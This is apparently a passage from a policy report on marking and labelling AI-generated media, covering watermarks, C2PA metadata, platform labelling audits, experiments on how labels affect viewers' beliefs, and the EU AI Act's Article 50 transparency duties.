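Gowal and colleagues suggest combining fingerprints with watermarks because they tend to fail in different ways. A watermark detector is more likely to miss a picture, while a fingerprint search is more likely to produce a false match. If a company accepts a picture as its own only when both checks find a match, it will make fewer false attributions but miss more of its own pictures.

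### How the options compare

C2PA metadata can be attached to images, video and audio, and version 2.3 of the standard added plain text documents. If someone retypes a paragraph, the copy loses the metadata but keeps a text watermark, because the watermark is in the words themselves.

| Option | Type of media | Who has to cooperate | What it means if a check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark or disclaimer | All | The creator, generator company or platform | Nothing about where the content came from |
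| C2PA metadata | Images, video, audio, documents | The maker of the camera or generator, and the editing tools and websites that handle the file later | Nothing, because signing is optional and files can lose their metadata |
| Invisible watermark | Images, video, audio | The generator company, which also controls who can use the detector | The detector didn't find that company's mark |
| Text watermark | Longer passages with some freedom in wording | The company that runs the language model | Very little if the passage is short or someone has rewritten it |
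| Detector that needs no mark | All, with varying accuracy | Only whoever runs the detector | AI-made content is less likely, if the detector works well on current generators |
| Fingerprint matching | Any type the company stores | The generator company | The company has no close match in its current records |

If these checks find nothing, that doesn't prove the content is real. In the wildfire example, the pictures the detector didn't flag still include 100 fakes, or about one in a thousand. That is better than the one in a hundred before the check, but it depends on the detector finding 90 percent of fakes.

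A scammer who uses a freely downloadable model can avoid every option in the table except the detector that needs no mark. Organisations that want people to believe them have more choice. A wildfire agency could sign its own evacuation maps without anyone's help, and a resident with the right app could confirm that a map came from the agency. But if the agency signed only some of its maps, the resident couldn't assume that an unsigned map was fake.

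## Do marks survive online, and what risks do they carry?

Many labels on social media depend on platforms finding the marks that generators add. Journalists and researchers have tested how often this works by posting AI-made files to major platforms. In an October 2025 test, platforms labelled about a third of the files. In a smaller test in September 2026, which used different generators, platforms labelled 61 percent.

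### Do generators mark their output?

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found machine-readable marks in the output of only 19 of 50 popular image generators in early 2025. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models used marks, but most of the other generators, many of them apps built on someone else's model, did not. The most common mark was metadata, which is easy to lose. Only eight generators used an invisible watermark.

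The best-known tools are now better at marking their output. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 pictures and videos with ten widely used AI tools, and 15 of the files had at least one machine-readable mark. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible mark. An EU marking requirement had begun to apply seven weeks earlier and may explain part of the change. But the researchers didn't test the kind of small app that did worst in 2025, so generators that don't mark their output may still be common.

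### What platforms did with marked files

In October 2025 reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to click to see. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. All eight platforms removed the credentials, so a suspicious viewer had nothing to check. But one video can't show how often each platform fails.

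Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger test that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Pinterest did best with images, labelling 55 percent correctly. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse because they know how they mark it.

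Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, and LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first at 67 percent.

LinkedIn and Pinterest could each read the marks of two companies out of three. IPTC reports that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google.

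Meta stored its disclosure in ordinary IPTC photo metadata, an older format without a signature. Google and OpenAI put theirs in C2PA records but used different versions of the standard. LinkedIn apparently looked only for C2PA records and Instagram only for the IPTC field. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex records. IPTC recommends that generators write the disclosure in both formats. Although IPTC has an interest in promoting its own format, the advice is sensible because the files already contained the disclosure and the platforms were checking the wrong part of the metadata.

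Results were better by September 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted all 17 of their files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube as well. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
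| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Instagram's improvement is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 17 files, although the choice of generators could account for some of it. The failures were still inconsistent. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed both OpenAI files, which contained it. YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although it had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. Yet it labelled the Luma video, which had no machine-readable mark, possibly because of a detection system it introduced in May.

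Platforms label AI content less often in posts by the public than in test uploads with intact marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and examined 400 of the posts by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, using a definition based on EU guidelines that covers realistic scenes as well as people. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform's AI label. The median deepfake in the study had 160,000 views.

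The other 29 may have come from generators that add no mark, or their marks may have been lost by accident or removed on purpose. The researchers couldn't tell which, so the figure doesn't measure how many people tried to evade labels.

They also found five posts with an AI label in which they could see no clear sign of AI, even after a long look. If those labels were right, the platforms caught fakes that specialists missed. That is a good argument for marks, because ordinary viewers are bad at spotting fakes by eye.

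Some labels are easy to overlook. On Instagram, only 60 percent of the AI labels in the study were directly visible, and viewers had to open the post's description to see the rest. On YouTube, 82 percent were directly visible.

The platforms are still changing their practices. In November, X was testing an automated way to tag posts that AI may have generated, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). In December, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling their AI images and videos. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Facebook was changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. That gives honest but forgetful users a reason to disclose, but a fake that Facebook failed to identify would keep its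 full reach.

### Can people check a mark themselves?

Viewers wouldn't have to rely on platforms if every generator company offered a good public detector. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers and found them from only six. Only one of the six detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

Cropping caused some checks to fail. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) reported on a Reuters test of a tool that Meta had previewed that week. The tool recognised 45 percent of cropped images, according to Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark is designed to survive common edits but may not survive heavy cropping, according to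 EBU (2026), the alliance of European public broadcasters.

EBU staff also saw Google's SynthID detector fail on a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. Google's near-perfect results in its own tests could still be accurate, because photographing a screen is harsher than most of the edits Google tried. But the public has few independent figures to compare with Google's, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that even the EU's new rule doesn't require independent testing of the marks.

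### Accidental loss

Metadata is the easiest mark to lose, because software can copy a picture without copying the information stored with it. A screenshot is a new file and contains none of the original's metadata. Platforms usually re-encode uploads, saving them again in a smaller or more convenient format, and this often removes the metadata. They also have good reason to delete some metadata, such as the coordinates of the house where somebody took a photo.

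Saving a file can remove its provenance data. The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its credentials if the user saved it with Sora's download button, but not if they saved it from the browser's menu. Indicator lost a video's metadata by saving it to a laptop before posting it elsewhere. Someone who saves a clip to send to relatives can therefore remove the disclosure without knowing it was there.

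Invisible watermarks survive this better. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, the platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect the watermarks they look for. TikTok also wrote its own AI labels into the downloaded files, including as C2PA data. So platforms can pass the disclosure on when a video moves to another site, but most don't.

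### Deliberate removal and forgery

Someone trying to remove a mark is much more likely to succeed than these accidents suggest. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that no method is foolproof. Skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks. The report cites experiments in which researchers removed nearly all the watermarks from pictures or sound with very little loss of quality. Its pessimism is more convincing because Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in defending these tools.

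Less skilled attempts to remove watermarks often fail. In five tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, Google's Gemini chatbot still recognised images from Google's generator after someone had removed their watermarks, presumably the visible ones. Five tests are very few, but the result fits the idea that a hidden watermark is a useful backup when people remove only the visible one.

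Combining a watermark with C2PA metadata helps against accidental loss but much less against deliberate removal, which none of the combinations Young and colleagues assessed reliably resists. According to The Decoder, the researchers modelled 60 combinations of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and 20 gave a high-confidence result. All 20 relied on a valid C2PA record, either in the file or recovered through a watermark. Some of the 60 combinations are far more common than others, so checks don't necessarily succeed a third of the time.

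Forging a mark can do more harm than removing one, because a forged mark misleads viewers, while a missing mark leaves them roughly as informed as they were before. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, a forged AI watermark on a genuine wildfire photo could lead a platform to label it AI-generated. They rate signed C2PA records, but not watermarks, as resistant to forgery.

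The photographer could struggle to get such a label removed. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal AI labels the platform puts on their own work. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that YouTube lets creators remove labels that come from its new detection system, but not labels based on signals it considers more reliable. That policy is reasonable when the signals are authentic, but if someone forged one, the creator would be unable to remove the false label.

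Public detectors also make attacks easier, because attackers can use them to check whether they have removed a mark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before a company makes its detector public. But residents can't check a suspicious wildfire video with a detector that only the company can use.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI's servers can add a watermark to a picture made with ChatGPT before sending it to the user. Some developers instead publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The accompanying software may add a watermark, but users can remove that step. The developer never sees the picture and has no record of it to search later.

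Developers have tried to build the watermark into the model itself. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published Stable Signature, a method that alters part of an image model so that it watermarks every picture it makes, without a separate watermarking step that users could delete. The following year, another group showed that someone with a copy of the model could remove the watermarking with little loss of picture quality. Building in the watermark still helps with people who use the model without modifying it, and they are probably the majority of users.

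Legislators can instead put duties on the businesses around these models. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* explains that under the EU's rules, the provider of a finished system, such as an app or website, must mark its output even if it uses a free, open-source model. The developer of the underlying model has no such duty unless it also offers a system. Responsibility is less clear when a site such as Hugging Face hosts someone else's model and adds a page where visitors can try it. From January 2027, California will go further by banning hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add durable marks.

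These rules can apply to apps and hosting sites, but not to copies people have already downloaded. For those, platforms need detectors that work without a mark. Nvidia introduced one for video in the summer of 2026, aimed at broadcasters and content moderators. The EBU reports "mixed results" from trying the demo.

### Could a provenance record expose its author?

ISED warns in the discussion paper that systems for tracking the origin of content could also identify who created or published it. The risk depends on what information these systems record.

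C2PA doesn't require the author's name. The details The Washington Post reported from the Sora video were the tool's name, a statement that the video was made with generative AI, and OpenAI as the issuer, none of which identifies the user. A draft of the EU's code of practice on marking encouraged companies to record the AI system, its provider, the time and the type of edit, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). These details don't name the user either, although an exact time could help a company find the right account in its own logs.

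Camera records are riskier because the signature may identify a photographer even if they remove the location. If a camera signs every picture with its own certificate, anyone can see that two pictures came from the same camera. A protester who posts holiday photos under their own name and footage of a march anonymously could be identified by comparing the two.

Microsoft describes several ways for C2PA signers to reduce this risk, from pseudonyms to stronger forms of anonymity that let people confirm a signature is genuine without learning whose it is. It has released an open-source prototype of the most private techniques. This is encouraging, but the prototype would need more development before photographers could turn it on as a camera setting.

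A mark that deliberately identified the user would harm privacy much more. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding user-identifying information in AI-generated content, so that investigators could trace it under controlled conditions after someone misuses it. This could help police find the maker of a sexual deepfake, but also help a government find the maker of a satirical video. An ordinary user could neither see the code nor delete it. A careful offender could avoid it by running a downloaded model, so it would mostly expose people who hadn't thought they had anything to hide.

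ISED's concern therefore gives little reason to oppose a notice that an AI tool made a picture, but it is a strong objection to any requirement that the notice identify the user.

### When a trusted camera signs the wrong picture

A C2PA record also depends on the security of the device that signs it. In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within weeks, a photographer showed that the camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken, and that picture would then pass a check as an authentic photograph. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

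The system is supposed to deal with such a failure by revoking certificates, and in this case someone reported the flaw publicly. A person who wanted to use it for propaganda would have kept it secret. Revocation also harms honest photographers, who lose a working certificate because of a mistake in the camera's design.

Young and colleagues argue that a conventional camera without a network connection can't provide high-confidence provenance. They want manufacturers to do the signing in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that the camera's other software can't tamper with. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a certificate can show how secure the signing device is. A news agency could use that to decide which pictures need more checking. Most Facebook users won't know what a security level means, so the platform would have to turn it into a simple warning or leave out the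 weaker records.

### Honest users and determined deceivers

The audits and removal experiments support ISED's view that catching deliberate deception may require different methods than supporting honest disclosure. An advertising agency that wants viewers to know it used AI can leave the marks in place and also use the platform's disclosure option. Better standards would fix many of the failures in the audits, such as Pinterest's trouble with Google's metadata, but would do little to stop a scammer who picks a model that adds no mark, or who removes the mark and tests the result before posting.

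Partial coverage can still make deception harder. Removing a hidden watermark takes some skill, time or money, and many people who post misleading pictures won't make the effort. Someone who fakes a wildfire picture to gain followers will probably use a popular app and post whatever it produces. This argument is much weaker for organised fraud, because the money scammers took from the Lloyds alone would easily pay for an afternoon's work removing a watermark.

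The benefit to authentic publishers is more convincing, because they want their marks to survive and only need to show that their own material is real. Young and colleagues expect synthetic media to eventually outnumber authentic media. They recommend using provenance to certify real photographs, transcripts and documents as well as to disclose AI content.

A wildfire agency could already sign its evacuation maps, but a platform that strips metadata would remove the signatures when the agency posted the maps. For now, the agency would do better to keep the signed maps on its own website and post links to them.

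## Do labels help people judge what they see?

Even if a mark survives and the platform finds it, the label is useful only if it changes what viewers think or do. The consultation's first question was whether knowing what is AI-made would increase people's trust. In experiments, labels are fairly good at helping people recognize that AI made something, but they are less good at helping people judge whether a claim is true, and they often do little to reduce the content's influence.

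*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. About 76 percent of those who saw labels wanted them on real social media platforms. Labels would therefore probably be popular, but people may like them even if they offer little protection.

### Recognising AI-made content

Most people believe labels about authorship. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed readers AI-written messages about public policy, labeled as the work of either an AI model or a human expert. About 95 percent of readers who saw the AI label and 89 percent of those who saw the human-expert label believed it. *It Works When It Works* found in two experiments with political images that AI labels made people see less human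 involvement in a picture whether or not AI had made it, so people can find a mistaken label on a real photograph as convincing as a correct label on a fake.

Warnings about video were less convincing. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which some participants read a warning before watching a deepfake. It said the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, 69, 82 and 60 percent of the warned participants said they thought the video was a deepfake. The groups were small, with 34 to 75 people each.

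In the third experiment, 30 people accepted that the video was fake. When explaining why, 24 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, and only six mentioned the warning. As generators improve, viewers will find fewer flaws to confirm a warning.

### Believing the right things

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how an image was made with labels that warn of deception. In October 2023, each of 3,223 Americans saw one social media post with a misleading AI-made image. An "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27.

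A drop of 0.14 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.27 to about the 39th. These effects are small, but they could add up if millions of people see a post.

In December 2023 the researchers tested combined labels on another 4,356 Americans. A label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The "AI-Generated" label alone had no clear effect on people's willingness to share the post in either experiment. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI reduced willingness to share. One of these read "Artificial", which is the closest of the tested labels to "synthetic content", the wording in Bill C-34. The effects on sharing were weaker in the second experiment.

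For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025, half with real photographs and half with AI images, and asked whether the events in them had happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and the harsher "Misleading" label lowered it by about the same amount, 0.28. However, smaller text under "Misleading" also disclosed the use of AI, so both groups learned how the images were made.

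Believing a claim less is an improvement only if the claim is false. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so their participants could have done well by doubting everything with a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided this problem by combining true and false claims with both AI-made and human-made images. Each participant judged 24 posts, and some participants saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of the AI images.

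When a false claim came with an AI image, 84.9 percent of judgements were correct with a label and 82.1 percent without. Out of 1,000 people who saw such a post, about 28 fewer would believe it if it were labelled. But labels also made participants more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI images and to accept false claims illustrated with real photographs.

The researchers measured how well people told true claims from false ones overall:

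d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score z(H) − z(F) measures how well a person tells true claims from false ones. H is the share of true claims the person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who can't tell the difference accepts both equally often and scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At their typical level of caution, participants with these scores would accept about 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones without labels, and about 40 percent of true claims and 25 percent of false ones with them.

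The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse at judging claims. But it counts against the hope that labels make people think harder about what is true. Participants seem to have taken the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true.

During a wildfire, it would be a mistake to judge whether a post is true by whether its image has an AI label. Readers would be more likely to doubt a town's accurate evacuation notice if it was illustrated with an AI-made picture of a burning hillside, and more likely to believe a prankster's false evacuation order if it came with a real, unlabelled photograph.

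### Persuasion after a label

Readers can know that AI wrote an argument and still find it convincing. Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans for their views on a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read an AI-written message about it. On average, the messages moved their support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any effect of the label is probably under two points.

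The study's conditions favoured AI. The label credited an "expert AI model", the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and few people have firm views on the chosen topics. Readers had little reason to reject a sound argument just because a machine wrote it, so the result may not apply to a dishonest advertisement.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes contrary evidence from an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than a human. But people can rate an argument poorly and still be swayed by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's views directly, which makes their result more informative.

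Deepfakes of people are more troubling, because a video known to be fake is worthless as evidence, yet some viewers still rely on it after a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky made a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 32 of 37 viewers who got no warning judged him guilty because of what he said. Of those who had read that this particular video was a deepfake, 16 of 34 still did. In a control group, where noise drowned out the confession, only 5 of 48 judged him guilty because of the video.

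Some of these people may have doubted the warning, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 participants who said the video was fake still relied on it to find Carter guilty. The fictional setting may have contributed, since participants had almost no other evidence and may have assumed the video was part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out.

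A larger experiment gave a similar result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in the United Kingdom read an account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of being the driver. Warning viewers that the video was a deepfake and probably false reduced their belief in the politician's guilt, but they still believed it more than people who had not seen the video.

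PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study that used deepfakes of the American politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than real videos, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. A teacher shown shouting racist abuse in a fake video could therefore lose some parents' respect even if Facebook labelled the video immediately.

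### Does unlabelled content gain credibility?

In its discussion paper, ISED worries that people may assume unlabelled content is authentic. Similarly, when some headlines have a fact-check warning, readers find the others more believable, perhaps because they think somebody has checked those too. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect.

There is fairly good evidence that labelling only some AI images makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. In the German experiment, only three of the six AI images had a label. People who saw labels rated the unlabelled posts as slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect in two experiments with a total of 11,044 participants. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling increased their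 participants' belief in false claims shown with real photographs, although they note that an earlier experiment with headlines found no such spillover.

Small gains in credibility for unlabelled posts could add up, because most posts in a feed have no label. If each gained about a fifth as much credibility as a labelled post lost, as in the experiment, five unlabelled posts would together gain about as much as one labelled post lost. That proportion might not hold in a feed where labels are rarer than in the experiment.

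Some of the increase in trust is also welcome, because people who trust real photographs more are better informed. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a clear increase in trust for real photographs and a smaller, statistically uncertain one for unlabelled AI images. The study was too small to establish that the two increases differ, so it is still unclear how much of the extra trust goes to fakes.

Labelling some content can make people trust unlabelled content more, and explaining the rules may not prevent this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this "implied truth effect" persisted even when researchers told participants how the labelling worked. A platform that labels a third of its deepfakes therefore can't rely on a help page to keep users from trusting the rest.

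### True content and real recordings

Labels can also make people doubt true information. This side effect has the most support because it appears with both text and images. Besides the results from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels reduced people's belief in political news posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were accurate.

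*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found the same for headlines, including ones that people had written. Readers seemed to assume that AI had produced the whole article without human supervision. If so, a more specific label, such as "AI translation, checked by an editor", might make readers less skeptical of an accurate story.

The research isn't unanimous. *It Works When It Works* found that labels had no effect on whether people thought political images were truthful. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made correct science posts less credible and, according to The Debrief, false ones more credible. The finding about false posts conflicts with most of the other experiments, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

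The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest person gains when the public knows about deepfakes. For example, a politician caught on a real recording can call it a fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes this as one way deepfakes could reduce trust in authentic video.

Clark and Lewandowsky also put their deepfake warning on a real video of the confession. In the second experiment, 35 of 39 people who saw no warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 25 of 38 who had read that it was a deepfake. In the third, which used a different video, the false warning had no statistically clear effect.

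This is only indirect evidence of a liar's dividend, because the warning appeared to come from the social media platform. Viewers might give less weight to a denial from the accused, who has an obvious motive to lie. The experiment is more directly relevant to real videos mistakenly labelled as fake, since such a label could support a corrupt official's denial and appear to come from a neutral source.

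### Do people tire of labels?

The other side effect in the discussion paper is that people may ignore labels that are everywhere. ISED calls the same problem with chatbot notices "disclosure fatigue". Experience with cookie banners makes it plausible, but the experiments described here lasted minutes, which is too short to test for fatigue that would develop over months.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment on AI-written text with a representative sample of British adults. The label reduced perceived accuracy less when the researchers had first drawn participants' attention to the use of AI to write text. This suggests that labels could have less effect as people become more familiar with AI. They would then be less useful as warnings about fakes, but would also do less unfair damage to the credibility of accurate content.

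The image experiments show no sign of this so far. The "AI-generated" label had a larger effect in Germany in 2025 than in the United States in 2023, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to show a trend.

Fatigue and the implied truth effect also require opposite remedies. A platform can reduce false confidence in unlabelled posts by labelling more AI content, but the extra labels can add to fatigue. When Meta applied a broad rule, people complained that it had put "Made with AI" on their own photographs, some of which they had only retouched. The company then changed the wording to "AI Info", which causes less offence but gives viewers less information.

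### Do people understand Content Credentials?

There is little evidence on whether people notice Content Credentials in everyday use. They can't notice credentials that a platform has removed, and few will see a notice they have to click to open.

People who do notice a credential may misread it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment with similar provenance indicators in which participants confused the credibility of the indicator with the credibility of the content. If someone photographs a screen showing a fake wildfire, a valid signature on the photograph could therefore persuade some viewers that the fire is real.

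Poor explanations make this more likely. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the C2PA standard, argues that promotional material and public statements have sometimes exaggerated what the standard can do, so the public may trust it too much. Young and colleagues also warn of misplaced trust, noting that there was no guidance yet on how a credential's display should reflect the security of the device that signed it. Without such guidance, a viewer may see the same symbol for a well-protected camera and a poorly protected one.

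### Does media literacy training help?

Guo and colleagues found that training can help people spot fakes from a particular generator, but general lessons about deepfakes have had mixed results. In the earlier studies that Clark and Lewandowsky review, some lessons made people less willing to share deepfakes or less affected by the misinformation in them. Others didn't help people detect deepfakes and made them distrust real videos.

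In their second experiment, some participants read only a general warning that deepfake videos exist. They were no more likely than unwarned viewers to think the video they watched was fake, but they were less sure of Carter's guilt, even when the video was real. A public awareness campaign with the same message could make residents hesitate over a genuine evacuation video.

Internet skills may be more useful than labels. In the German experiment, people with better skills were less likely to believe the AI images. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to training, so the skills may not be the cause.

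ISED names several Canadian organisations that have invested in public literacy, including the national AI institutes and the research organisation CIFAR, but reports no results. Evaluations of these programs should test participants on real content as well as fakes, because a test using only fakes would give high scores to people who had learned to distrust everything.

### Which labels does the evidence favour?

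The evidence favours labels on particular items over general warnings. For misleading content, the wording that worked best in the American experiments combined a description of how the image was made with a warning that it could deceive people. The German result makes it less certain that a harsher warning works better, but doesn't suggest that it does harm when the image is misleading.

For harmless AI content, "AI-generated" is a better label than "deepfake" or "manipulated" because it is neutral. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which people correctly linked "AI-generated" to AI but took the other two terms to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. Most of these experiments tested words, so a symbol such as the EU's common icon would need separate tests.

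A platform that uses both kinds of label has to decide which content is misleading. Software that reads a watermark can't do that, because the watermark is the same on a joke and a fraud. The stronger label therefore needs fact-checkers or some other human judgement, which is slow and expensive during an emergency.

Another option is to label authentic content. In the fact-checking research that Pawelczyk and colleagues describe, a "Verified" label on checked headlines offset the implied truth effect. A similar label for authenticated photographs might help, and YouTube already tells viewers when C2PA data shows that a camera captured a video. But viewers could assume that a video labelled "captured with a camera" is true.

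### From an experiment to a feed

Participants in these experiments were paying attention. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told theirs to look for false claims and explained the labels beforehand. Someone scrolling on a phone may spend a few seconds on a post and miss the label, which would reduce its effect. But a hurried viewer who notices the label may rely on it more, because they have no time to consider the claim.

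The benefit of labels also depends on how many false posts carry them. If a label prevents 28 out of 1,000 people from believing a false post, but only a third of such posts have one, the average benefit is about nine people in 1,000. The experiments also left out much of what people use to judge a real post. Höltervennhoff's and Pawelczyk's teams both blurred the account names, so participants couldn't tell whether a post came from a stranger or the local fire department.

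Only 49 of the 2,231 participants in those two experiments were 65 or over, even though older people had some of the largest reported losses to deepfake scams in Canada. None of the experiments described in detail here recruited in Canada, and their results may not apply to labels worded in French.

People's stated intentions to share content are also a poor measure of their behaviour. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "AI-Generated" made no clear difference to stated intentions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which engagement fell for labelled content. If creators lose viewers when they disclose their use of AI, some will stop disclosing it.

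Platforms are best placed to test whether labels help, because they can compare how users respond to the same posts with and without a label. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* calls on companies that build AI tools or distribute AI content to share more data on how labels affect audiences.

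## What does the European Union require?

The European Union (EU) has passed rules on both hidden marks and visible labels for AI-generated content. They are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and apply to any company that offers an AI system in the EU, including Canadian companies such as Cohere.

The Act puts duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a start-up that builds an image app on someone else's model is the provider of that app. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, as an advertising agency does when it makes a video with one. ISED uses "deployers" to mean those who build AI into the products and services they offer. The EU would treat many of them as providers, so a proposal to make deployers responsible would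 apply to different groups in Canada and the EU.

### Hidden marks and visible labels

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the technology. The duty covers harmless content, such as a video of the CN Tower taking off, as well as deceptive content, such as a fake wildfire.

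Under Article 50(4), deployers must visibly disclose only two kinds of content: deepfakes, and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles an existing person, thing, place, organisation or event, and that someone would wrongly take to be real or true. Like the definition in Bill C-34, this covers a fake image of a burning hillside with no people in it, but it excludes fakes made without AI, which the bill covers. The disclosure must be clear and reach people no later than when they first see or hear the content.

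The labelling duty has a large gap, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A parent who makes a fake video of a teacher out of spite has no duty to label it, and neither does a teenager who fakes a wildfire for fun. Investment scammers are probably deployers, but they won't label their own fraud. In all these cases, the only disclosure that Article 50 secures is the generator's hidden mark, which people will find only if they check for it.

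Article 50 also puts no duty on platforms as such. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society and reduce them, and it lists labelling deepfakes as one way to reduce them. Bill C-34 does roughly the opposite of Article 50, placing its labelling duty only on platforms.

Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks a fine of at most €600,000.

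### When the rules took effect

The transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had changed the timetable. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August got until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Providers of newer systems had to comply immediately, and deployers got no extra time.

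This four-month grace period was a compromise. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed six months and the member states agreed, while the European Parliament wanted three, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| Date | What the rules require from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers label deepfakes and certain texts; providers mark the output of new systems |
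| 2 December 2026 | Providers also mark the output of systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers that signed the Code of Practice make their watermark detectors work together |

Both duties are therefore fully in force in December 2026. Deployers don't have to label content they published before August, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

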